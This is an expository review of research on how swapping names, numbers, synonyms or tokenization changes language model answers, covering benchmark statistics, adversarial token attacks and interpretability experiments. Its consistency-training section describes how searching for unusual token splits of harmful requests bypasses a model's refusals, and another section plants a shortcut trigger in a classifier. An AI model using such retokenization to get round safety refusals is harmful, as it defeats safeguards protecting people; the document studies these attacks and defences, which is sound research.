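If the swap did no systematic harm, a changed answer would be as likely to improve as to get worse. McNemar's test, which Jiang and colleagues used, measures how far the counts depart from that even split:

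z = (64 − 22) / √(64 + 22) ≈ 4.5

A result this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in a million. But the same net loss of 42 could come from 240 answers getting worse and 198 getting better. In that case z would be only 2.0, and the swap would have changed 438 of the 500 results. A reader who sees only the drop of 8.4 points can't tell these cases apart.

A swap can change many of a model's results without changing its overall accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced celebrities in 100 puzzles with people who have ordinary names. With a few worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-8B got 13 puzzles wrong that it had previously got right, and 13 right that it had previously got wrong. Some of these 26 changes may come from randomness in the model's output, which an experimenter can estimate by asking the same question twice.

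In most of their tests, Jiang and colleagues looked only for a change in the direction they expected, which hides some effects. In one test, they took faulty arguments of the form "All roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly" and rephrased "all" and "some". GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step, lost 60 right answers out of 200 and gained 3. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 1 and gained 20, which is also very unlikely to be chance. Because Claude 3 Sonnet improved, the paper's table lists a p-value of 1 and no effect for it.

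The evidence about particular names is weaker than Jiang and colleagues suggest. The Bob example differs from the Linda example in more than the name. It also has a different biography and a job that suits it, and its correct option comes second instead of first. Any of these differences could have affected the models. The celebrity test changed less, but their table shows a significant effect in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt, although they write that the results lead them to reject every null hypothesis. Thirteen of those 19 came from prompts without worked examples, so adding one or two seems to have removed much of the effect.

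### New names and numbers in school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They set conditions on the blanks, for example that a division must give a whole number, and filled in each template 50 times. This produced 5,000 new problems in 50 sets of 100.

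Changing a name doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer has got at least one version wrong. Changing a number requires a new answer, which the researchers calculated from the template. If the model gets the new problem wrong, it may have missed the change, or the new arithmetic may have been harder.

The main comparison changed names and numbers together. The table gives results for eight of the 25 models. Where the paper lists two versions of a model, the table uses the instruction-tuned one.

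| Model | Original 100 problems (%) | New problems, average (%) | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the performance of all models drops, but three of the 25 scores in their table rise. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, both models have the same score on the new problems, so the table may contain copying errors. GPT-4o's score barely changed, so even in 2024 the effect was not common to all language models.

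When the researchers changed only the names, most models' average scores stayed close to their scores on the original problems. When they changed only the numbers, the averages fell further and scores varied more between sets. In a separate experiment, they added irrelevant clauses instead of replacing text, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%.

### The dispute over the statistics

The score on the original problems is the least certain number in the comparison because it comes from only 100 questions. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.034, which gives a 95% range of about 80% to 94%. Its average of 79.1% on the new problems is just below that range. For Phi-3.5-mini, the range is about 82% to 94%, which barely includes its new average of 82.1%.

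Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as an exact value and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it, and found that most of the drops were significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used the Mirzadeh paper as a case study in weak statistics. They argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores, and found that the results were not significant under that test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this finding follows from the critics' assumptions, but reject the assumptions.

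They reply that someone who understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, so any variation counts against a model. Gemma-2-9B failed some renamed problems whose originals it had solved. Their point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that average accuracy falls on new problems, which was the main claim.

The spread between sets is also about what we would expect from a model that makes occasional errors, though an ideal solver would show none. Gemma-2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. If it had a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, chance alone would give sets of 100 a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 × 100) ≈ 4.1 problems. The actual standard deviation was 3.0.

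The critics' test has a fault of its own. It treats the two sets of problems as unrelated, although every new problem shares a template with an original, and ignoring that link usually makes a test too cautious. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used the link. They ran 20 of the open models again and, for each one, fitted the equation

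log-odds of a right answer = dᵢ + βv

Here dᵢ is how easy template i is for the model, and v is 1 for a new problem and 0 for an original. Because each template has its own dᵢ, a template's difficulty doesn't bias the comparison between versions. If β is negative, the new problems are harder for the model than the originals. The researchers refitted the equation on 2,000 random resamples of the templates to see how much β depended on which 100 templates were used.

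The change was significant for 8 of the 20 models. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the effect is probably real for some models. The other 12 may also have been affected, since a test with 100 original problems can easily miss a small effect.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the eight worked examples in the prompt by rewording them, dividing them into headed sections, or having the model write a Python function to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four new formats, which makes it hard to attribute to a fixed limit on those models' reasoning.

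### How much is harder arithmetic?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, but widened the ranges slightly to get enough valid problems. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new problems were systematically larger. They measured the load on each problem as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

where the sum covers every whole number written in digits. A problem that contains 12 and 60 has a γ of about 2.9, and one that contains 120 and 600 has a γ of about 4.9. When the researchers added γ to their equation, it accounted for the significant change in half of the remaining cases.

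Mirzadeh and colleagues think arithmetic is an unlikely explanation because models rarely make mistakes with numbers this small. They checked the calculations in Gemma-2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. This gap grows over a whole problem, which usually takes several steps. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of an error-free solution falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. On this rough estimate, arithmetic errors explain 2.3 points of Gemma-2-9B's 7.9-point drop, or less than a third.

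### Brand names for generic drugs

Patients often say "Tylenol" for the drug listed as "acetaminophen" in a medical exam. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the choice of name affects a model's answers. Unlike most synonym swaps, swapping drug names requires no judgement about shades of meaning, because an official drug vocabulary matches brand names to generic drugs.

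A drug vocabulary linked 2,271 generic drugs to 6,961 brands. Experts narrowed the list to one brand per drug, and a program swapped the names in two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions that the new name made inaccurate or ambiguous. The final test, called RABBITS, has 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Because the exams seldom used brand names, nearly all the swaps replace a generic name with a brand name, so the researchers reported results only for that direction.

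Accuracy fell by an average of 4% after the swap. Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, and every open model with at least seven billion parameters did worse. Commercial models started out more accurate and lost less. The larger open models lost more than the smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller ones were mostly guessing and had fewer right answers to lose.

When Gallifant and colleagues asked the models directly to match brand names with generics, the larger ones were right more than 97% of the time, so a failure to match the names can't explain much of this. Still, brand names were rarer than generic names in the training collections the researchers searched. A model may match a rare name correctly when asked, but fail to connect it with information about the drug while also working through a patient's symptoms.

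Many generic names also have an ending that marks the drug's class, which brand names usually lack. For example, the "-olol" in atenolol marks it as a beta blocker, but its brand name, Tenormin, has no such ending. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. For 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge. For another 12% to 18%, its answers seemed to come from the part of the name that marks the class. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) similarly reports that models rely too much on the names of Chinese drugs to identify their ingredients.

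If models in the RABBITS test relied on the same clue, the brand swap removed information they were using. The correct answer doesn't change, so the errors are real. But they would then come from shallow knowledge of the drugs, which training on more brand names might only partly fix.

### Memorised questions

Both GSM8K and the medical exams are public, so a model may have seen the questions and their answers in training. Gallifant et al. and Mirzadeh et al. both suggest that this inflated the scores on the original versions. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is mixed.

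In the mathematics test, memorisation and harder arithmetic could each explain why swapping numbers lowered accuracy more than swapping names. If a model has memorised that the answer to a problem is 48, changing Maria to Ahmed does no harm, but changing the numbers makes the memorised answer wrong. New numbers can also make the sums harder. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using new numbers that are no larger than the originals. If accuracy still fell, harder arithmetic would be a much less likely cause.

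Memorisation does not seem to be the main cause of the drug results. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training collection of about three trillion tokens, for runs of eight words from the exam questions. They found matches for 99% of the MedQA test questions but only 34% of those from MedMCQA. If brand names lowered accuracy mainly by disrupting memorised text, the drop should be larger on MedQA, but it was larger on MedMCQA.

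Gallifant and colleagues think the difference in contamination likely explains this result. They could be right if a model recognises a thoroughly memorised question even with a new drug name in it, and so still recalls the answer. Memorisation would then protect accuracy on MedQA, and the drop on MedMCQA would need another cause.

They also tested an OLMo model trained only on Dolma. Its accuracy stayed at 31.2% on MedQA and fell from 40.9% to 37.9% on MedMCQA. Both results are weak evidence of the swap's effect. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%, so the model had little memorised knowledge on MedQA for the swap to disrupt. The drop on MedMCQA is a net loss of about ten answers. If 20 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

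A famous puzzle gives clearer evidence that familiar wording helps. It asks for the smallest number of races needed to find the three fastest of 25 horses when at most five can race at once. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude solved the original more often than versions about other animals, such as bunnies. "Bunnies" is a common word, and changing the animal doesn't make the sums harder. The models had most likely learned the puzzle partly as a text about horses. This result concerns only one much-copied puzzle, though, and most exam questions are far less famous.

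### Renamed variables and functions

An experimenter can check that a swap in program code preserves the meaning by running the program, which avoids most disputes about whether synonyms mean the same thing. If every "total" in a program becomes "x", the program should return the same results, provided that "x" isn't already in use and no outside code refers to the old name.

Whether names in code should matter to the model depends on the task. Variable names don't affect what a program outputs, so a model that predicts different outputs when only those names change has made at least one error. But a human programmer explaining what the program is for would use the names as evidence too, so replacing "monthly_interest" with "x" would make that task harder for anyone. A false name, such as "add" for a function that multiplies, tests whether the model follows the code or the label, and misleading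 names also appear in real code.

The earlier example of removeLowercase and remove_lowercase comes from a task in which the model writes the function. The two names differ only in style and mean the same thing to a programmer, so the renaming shouldn't have made the model fail. But one failure doesn't show how common such errors are. To measure that, an experimenter would need to rename the functions across a set of tasks, run every finished program against the same checks, and count the programs that fail only after the renaming and those that pass only after it.

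### Consistency in current models

Newer models rarely fail questions this easy on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from the leading companies on 544 elementary questions about text and images. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best of the five on this stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

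These figures measure more than token substitution. Faisal describes variants that change the wording, objects or layout of a question, and a change to a picture is not a token swap in a text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam is therefore better evidence about general reliability than about sensitivity to names or synonyms.

The fall from about 97% to 86% is also close to what scattered errors would produce. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four in a family right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The 86% average is only slightly lower, so the variants needn't have been especially confusing. Someone who relies on the model every day would still soon get many wrong answers at an error rate of 3% per question.

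People also make mistakes on these questions. For its human baseline, *Humanity's First Exam* had four people answer each original question with only pen and paper, and kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Even on those, 90.8% of individual answers were correct, and a reviewer attributed all 50 wrong answers to human error rather than unclear questions. These results suggest that people who can solve easy problems still make mistakes fairly often, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' assumption that someone who understands a simple problem will almost never get a version of it wrong. An occasional error after a name change is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason, while a consistent shift in one direction is much stronger evidence that the name itself affects the answer.

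## Experiments on why a substitution changes the output

Searches and planned swaps can establish that a change of wording alters a model's answer, but not why. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- The attacker picks a token that moves the model's internal state further than a random token would.
- The replacement is rarer than the original, so the model has seen it less often.
- The model bases its answer on a few words, and the swap removes or adds one of them.
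- The model learned from only one token sequence for each text and copes badly with any other.

Several explanations can apply to the same substitution. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) gives the example of replacing "annoying" with "galling". The new word is rarer, the old one may have been important to the classifier's prediction, and the number of tokens may have changed. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary one factor and hold the rest fixed.

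### Chosen and random tokens at the same positions

Chan and colleagues altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways. To measure how much the output changed, they had the model continue both the clean and the altered passage, counted the edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, and divided by the length of the longer one. A score of 0 means the continuations are identical, and 1 means they are entirely different. On clean text, the smallest GPT-2 model had a negative log-likelihood of 3.92.

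| Change (GPT-2) | Negative log-likelihood at 5% / 30% / 50% | Output change at 5% / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 / 7.21 / 6.73 | 0.54 / 0.88 / 0.93 |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 5.91 / 7.19 / 6.96 | 0.51 / 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 / 8.57 / 10.24 | 0.18 / 0.58 / 0.67 |
| Random words | 4.67 / 7.38 / 8.56 | 0.21 / 0.57 / 0.66 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 / 5.43 / 6.07 | 0.13 / 0.42 / 0.54 |
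| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 / 6.02 / 6.93 | 0.11 / 0.39 / 0.51 |

The rows are hard to compare because the percentages refer to different units. Altering 5% of the characters damages about 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵), which probably explains much of why character changes have a large effect.

Negative log-likelihood is also an imperfect measure of damage. With random characters, it fell as the rate rose from 30% to 50%, even though the output changed more. It probably includes how improbable the altered text itself is under the model, and long runs of junk characters may become easier to predict.

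None of these six changes is an attack, so Chan and colleagues added one. They picked positions at random and used HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each. They ran the model on every shortlisted token and kept the most damaging one if it raised the negative log-likelihood. For the control, they put a random token at each position the attack had changed, so the two versions differed only in the choice of token.

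| Model | Negative log-likelihood at 5%, random → chosen | At 30%, random → chosen | Output change at 5%, random → chosen | At 30%, random → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 → 5.38 | 8.52 → 11.03 | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 → 5.07 | 8.41 → 9.87 | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 → 5.03 | 8.35 → 10.68 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 → 4.89 | 8.29 → 10.34 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.62 |
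| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 → 4.81 | 8.87 → 10.09 | 0.18 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 → 4.48 | 8.61 → 9.80 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.57 → 0.62 |

Chosen tokens did more damage than random ones in all 24 comparisons. Output change is a fairer test than negative log-likelihood, because the attack selected tokens to raise negative log-likelihood. At the 5% rate, GPT-2's output changed about 40% more with chosen tokens than with random ones. GPT-2's 8.52 differs slightly from the 8.57 in the first table because only the control matched the attack's positions.

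Most of the attack's strength came from running the model on the candidates. When Chan and colleagues cut the shortlist to the single token that the gradient ranked highest, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood at 30% was 8.91, not far above the random control. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65.

Chosen tokens also moved GPT-2's internal state further from its state on clean text. The researchers measured this at the 30% rate with centred kernel alignment, a score of how similarly two sets of activations are arranged. The larger shift therefore comes from the choice of token, not from the number or position of the swaps. But the same swaps produced both the shift and the changed output, so this comparison can't show that the larger shift caused the output to change.

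The six models are also small and old. None has much more than 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. The models' task was to continue Wikipedia passages, which has no right answer, so a changed output was not necessarily an error.

### Activation patching and copying heads

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a model carry an effect. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the procedure for a model that handles images and text, and it works the same way for text alone:

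1. Run the model on the clean input and save the output of one component, such as an attention head (a part that moves information between token positions).
2. Run the model on the altered input and record how its answer differs.
3. Run the altered input again, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the original answer comes back.

Chan and colleagues calculate the last step as

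recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) × 100%

Suppose the negative log-likelihood is 4 on the clean text and 8 on the altered text, and patching one head lowers it to 7.6. The recovery is (7.6 − 8) / (4 − 8), or 10%.

Researchers patched the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 and gave each head a copying score, which measured how often the head's five strongest predictions included the token it had just received, across 5,000 sampled tokens. Heads with higher copying scores tended to restore more of the original negative log-likelihood. The correlation was 0.74 for random token swaps and 0.60 for shuffled tokens, or 0.73 and 0.51 in a separate analysis that adjusted for each head's layer and overall strength.

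Each patch is an intervention, so high recovery shows that the patched head's output affects the result. The link to copying is only a correlation across heads, because a patch restores everything a head does. Heads that copy well may also do something else that matters, or may have more influence on the output in ways the adjustment missed. An experimenter could test copying directly by disabling it in a head while leaving the head's other effects intact. The patching covered only random swaps and shuffling, so it can't explain why chosen tokens do more damage.

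*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that when a model predicted the wrong letter for inputs containing an A, one attention head contributed more to the error than any other. The researchers identified this head by calculating how strongly each head's output favoured the wrong letter. That calculation alone doesn't show that the error would disappear without the head.

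### Rare replacements

Automated attacks usually replace words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found this for every dataset and attack it examined. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, the original words and their replacements differed in frequency by about 0.2 standard deviations when people wrote the attacks, compared with at least 0.5 for the automated attacks.

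This doesn't show that rarity causes the errors. Most words in a language are rare, so even a randomly chosen synonym for a common word will usually be rarer. A better test would compare swaps that changed the label with equally acceptable swaps that didn't.

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, controlled word frequency directly. They generated pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They made 67,000 pairs each from common, rare and very rare words, testing the same points of grammar in each set. In one pair from the very rare set, the grammatical sentence is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman", and the ungrammatical one replaces "lugged" with "lolled".

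Every base model (one not further trained to follow instructions) assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. But accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare words, so a lower probability does not necessarily lead to an error. Accuracy fell most where the correct answer depended on a property of the particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object.

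*LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports a sharp decline from frequent to rare words. The two results may be compatible, because White and Arase describe LongTail-Swap as measuring rarity in a known training collection. A typical word in their own rarest group still occurs about 70 times per billion words of ordinary text, so it would appear roughly 70,000 times in a trillion words of training data.

The best evidence that word rarity affects answers comes from school math problems. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite problems from GSM8K once in common words and once in uncommon words. They kept 738 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that both versions meant the same as the original.

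| Model | Uncommon wording (%) | Common wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 |

A gap of about eight points on all three models is unlikely to be chance, but the versions differ in more than word rarity. The prompt asked for "less common, more complex words" in one and "more common, simpler words" in the other, and whole sentences were rewritten. The scores are also oddly low. On both versions, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored below the 74% that Llama-3-8B scored on 100 original GSM8K problems in Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests. Something in the prompts or the scoring may have lowered the results. Experiments therefore support the claim that models assign lower probability to rare words, but the evidence that rarity by itself causes wrong answers is still mostly correlational.

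### Reliance on a few words

A classifier that relies heavily on one word should be easy to fool by changing that word. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created such a dependence on purpose in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2 to classify about 25,000 extracts from IMDB reviews, after inserting an actor's name into about 0.3% of them. One actor's name appeared only in favourable reviews and another's only in unfavourable ones.

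They then swapped names in about 10,000 test reviews. The model classified 84.1% of favourable reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54.3% with the name of the actor from the unfavourable reviews. On unfavourable reviews, the other actor's name lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the misleading name.

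An actor's name doesn't change whether a review is favourable, so these were errors. To check whether any new name would confuse the model, Eshuijs and colleagues also inserted random names of the same gender and token length. On favourable reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with a random name and 63.5% with the misleading one.

The researchers used path patching, which works like activation patching but also controls which later components receive the saved activation. They found a route from the model's first feed-forward layer, at the position of the name, through a few attention heads in the last layers. They then kept the random name in the text and patched in only the activations that the misleading name had produced along this route. Accuracy fell to 72.1%, a drop 57% as large as the one caused by the name itself. On unfavourable reviews, where the same name raises accuracy, the patch reproduced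 69% of the rise.

This is much stronger causal evidence than the link to copying heads, because the researchers reproduced over half of the effect by changing a small, specified part of the computation. However, they had deliberately introduced the model's dependence on a single word. The experiment shows that such dependence is enough for a harmless swap to cause a misleading output, but not how many ordinary attacks work this way.

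TextFooler's results fit the same explanation. With the same share of words changed, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews far more when it targeted the most influential words than when it picked positions at random. However, a few words also determine how a person would read many short reviews, and replacing those words is more likely to change the meaning. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a flaw in the model from reasonable reliance on the most informative words.

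### Same text, different tokens

Other experiments use retokenization, which changes only how a text is divided into tokens, as with the splits of "revolution" described earlier. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", which is normally one token but can also be represented as "prob" and "able" in the same vocabulary. The word is equally rare either way, so if the model's answer changes and its output involves no random choice, the different tokens must be the cause.

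Zheng and colleagues ran three models on 20 benchmarks with the normal division, with random finer divisions, and with one token per character. These are the average shares of their normal scores that the models kept:

| Model | Random division (%) | One token per character (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models had apparently learned a good deal about how their tokens fit together, even though their training used only the normal division. The percentages overstate how well the models did a little, because on a test with four options, a model that fell from 75% to guessing would still keep a third of its score.

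Dividing text into tokens in an unusual way can also improve a model's accuracy. The Llama tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The normal token sequence can therefore cause errors on ordinary text.

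In further tests, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to recognise oddly divided words but treat them as misspelled. It repeated such words correctly 92.0% of the time. But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but oddly divided, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The base version of the model repeated words about as well, yet base models wrote near-gibberish after oddly divided prompts. Zheng and colleagues think a base model continues the text in the same apparently misspelled style, while a model trained to answer instructions has learned to reply fluently whatever the prompt looks like. As evidence, they trained a small Llama model on instructions with and without the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. With the markers, 79% of the words it wrote after such prompts were common English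 words, compared with 7% without them.

Models may be less robust in other languages than English results suggest. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. When text was divided into tokens at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Languages whose words already split into many tokens tended to suffer more. This correlation doesn't establish that the splitting causes the larger losses, because such languages may also be scarcer in the training data.

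Jain and colleagues compared OLMo-2-7B's internal state at the end of a programming prompt when the prompt was divided into tokens in the normal way and in other ways. They repeated the comparison at different stages of the model's training. As training went on, the difference shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. The model therefore becomes less sensitive to how the text is divided, even without training on alternative divisions, but never entirely insensitive.

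### Random tokenization in training

If models are sensitive to unusual divisions because they trained on only one, training on several should reduce the sensitivity. Steger and colleagues tested this on Llama-1b with word puzzles that require attention to letters. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) with the normal division, the model scored 94.0%, but randomly dividing the test questions lowered its score by 29.8 percentage points. After fine-tuning with random divisions drawn evenly from all possible ones, it scored 92.8% on normal questions and six points more on randomly divided ones.

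Accuracy probably rose because small pieces expose the letters that the puzzles are about. The result may not fully carry over to tasks where spelling is irrelevant, but the main comparison is sound. The researchers changed how the training text was divided, and the sensitivity disappeared.

They also searched for the most damaging way to divide each question into tokens. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1% in the model trained on the normal division, while the best model trained on random divisions still scored 69.6%. A chosen division therefore lowers accuracy far more than a random one, as Chan and colleagues found for chosen tokens, and training on random divisions protects less well against chosen divisions than against random ones.

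Random divisions in the initial training of a 50-million-parameter model gave only mild protection, and adding them during fine-tuning helped much more. Steger and colleagues also put ten solved puzzles in the prompt of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, without changing the model. It scored 70.3% on randomly divided questions when the puzzles had the normal division and 81.7% when they had random divisions.

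### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues first measured the effect of splitting a single token. They tried all 526 possible splits in 20 sentences and recorded the probability that OLMo-2-7B assigned to a fixed continuation. The median split lowered this probability by only about 10%, and 39% of the splits raised it, but the worst split lowered it by a factor of about 56. Because only a few splits are very damaging, a search can find them but a random choice will usually miss them.

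They then trained models to respond the same way to every division of a prompt. In this consistency training, a frozen copy of the model processes the prompt with its normal division. The copy being trained processes the same prompt under eight random divisions, and the training penalises differences between the two copies' predictions or internal states. To save computation, the training uses only the normal division and the two random ones with the largest differences.

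Only the prompt is split into tokens at random. The researchers proved that if a reply had two equally likely splits, even a perfect model's average loss would be at least log 2, or 0.69, higher per reply, because the model couldn't predict which split would be used. Splitting the prompt at random adds no such loss, because the right reply depends on the prompt's text and not on how it's split.

The main tests measured how often OLMo-2-7B complied with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, after a search had chosen how each request was divided into tokens. Consistency training lowered the rate from 40.0% to 2.0%, though accuracy on ordinary benchmarks also fell somewhat. Similar training with only the normal division left the rate at 32.5%, so further training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training on varied divisions of harmless prompts left it at 31.5%, so the model also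 needed relevant prompts.

Wolf and colleagues also studied how the chosen divisions affected the model's internal state. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using that state, and another to identify the topic of a harmful request. As a control, they used random divisions that added as many tokens as the chosen ones.

| Division of the request | Recognised as harmful (%) | Topic identified (%) |
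|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 76.2 |
| Random, same number of added tokens | 60.3 | 57.1 |
| Chosen by search | 31.7 | 58.7 |

Random divisions damaged both kinds of information. The search further damaged only the information that normally leads the model to refuse. When the researchers added the missing signal back to the model's internal state, the model refused 79% of the 80 requests it had wrongly answered. Adding a random signal of the same size produced no refusals. The loss of the signal was therefore a cause of the wrong behaviour, at least in this model.

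Training on harmless prompts removed about three quarters of the distance that retokenization had put between the internal states for harmful requests, but it barely improved the model's behaviour. This complicates the idea that a chosen token works by moving the internal state further. The direction of a shift seems to matter more than its size, and Chan and colleagues measured only the size.

Of the four explanations, training on one token sequence per text has the strongest support, because researchers have varied both the input and the training while holding the text fixed. It can't directly explain a typed synonym swap, because the tokenizer also splits the new text in the normal way. But it seems to apply to misspellings, which break familiar words into unusual pieces. A few random character changes made OLMo-2-7B comply with 19.5% of the harmful requests, and consistency training cut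 this to 1% or less without using any misspelled text. Wolf and colleagues did not run the same test with synonyms. A rare synonym may also split into several pieces, so comparing rare and common synonyms with the same number of tokens would help separate the effect of rarity from that of tokenization.

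## Proofs about sensitivity and guaranteed robustness

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of positions where changing one symbol flips the output. Parity, which records whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones, is as sensitive as a function can be because changing any bit flips the output. For 11-bit strings, its sensitivity is 11 at every input.

Majority, which records whether ones outnumber zeros, is much less sensitive. If a string has nine ones and two zeros, no single change alters the answer. The answer can flip only if the bits are split 6 to 5 and the change is to one of the six. Of the 2,048 possible 11-bit strings, 924 (45%) are split this way, and each has a sensitivity of 6. The rest have a sensitivity of 0, so the average is about 2.7.

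A model is over-sensitive when a change to its input changes its output but not the right answer. High sensitivity isn't a fault in itself, since a correct parity program has to change its answer every time one input bit flips.

### Why transformers tend towards low sensitivity

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that combine information from different positions by weighted averaging. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of a long input only if its parameters are very finely tuned. Roughly, one token among n may contribute only about 1/n of an average. For that token to flip the output, later steps must magnify a tiny difference, which also magnifies tiny errors in the parameters.

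The proof uses a quantity called sharpness. Take a trained model, nudge its parameters slightly in a random direction, and average the squared change in its output. For a model that is wide relative to its depth and whose outputs are 1 or −1, even a minute nudge gives, on long enough inputs,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity / n) − a term that shrinks as the model gets wider

For parity, the average sensitivity is n, so the right-hand side is close to 1, which is as large a change as replacing every answer of 1 or −1 with 0. For majority, the average sensitivity grows only with the square root of n, so the right-hand side falls towards zero and the theorem gives no useful limit.

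Hahn and Rofin also trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower for majority and hardly rose. In another experiment, they trained models on part of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled at random. On the remaining strings, the models' answers matched a less sensitive function than the true one.

The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the running parity after each bit, because each step then depends on only two values, the previous parity and the next bit. Sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

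The theorem covers single-output functions and encoders, which are transformers like BERT that use the whole text at every position. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply to decoders, the design behind most models that generate text.

Low average sensitivity means most single changes to most inputs leave the output unchanged, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs or positions at random. Majority over 1,001 bits has an average sensitivity of about 25, so changing a random bit of a random string flips the answer only about 2.5% of the time. If the split is 501 to 500, however, about half of the possible changes flip it. A lukewarm film review may be similarly close to the line between positive and negative. Average sensitivity also measures only the effect of single changes, and several changes together can flip the answer on a less balanced input where no single change would.

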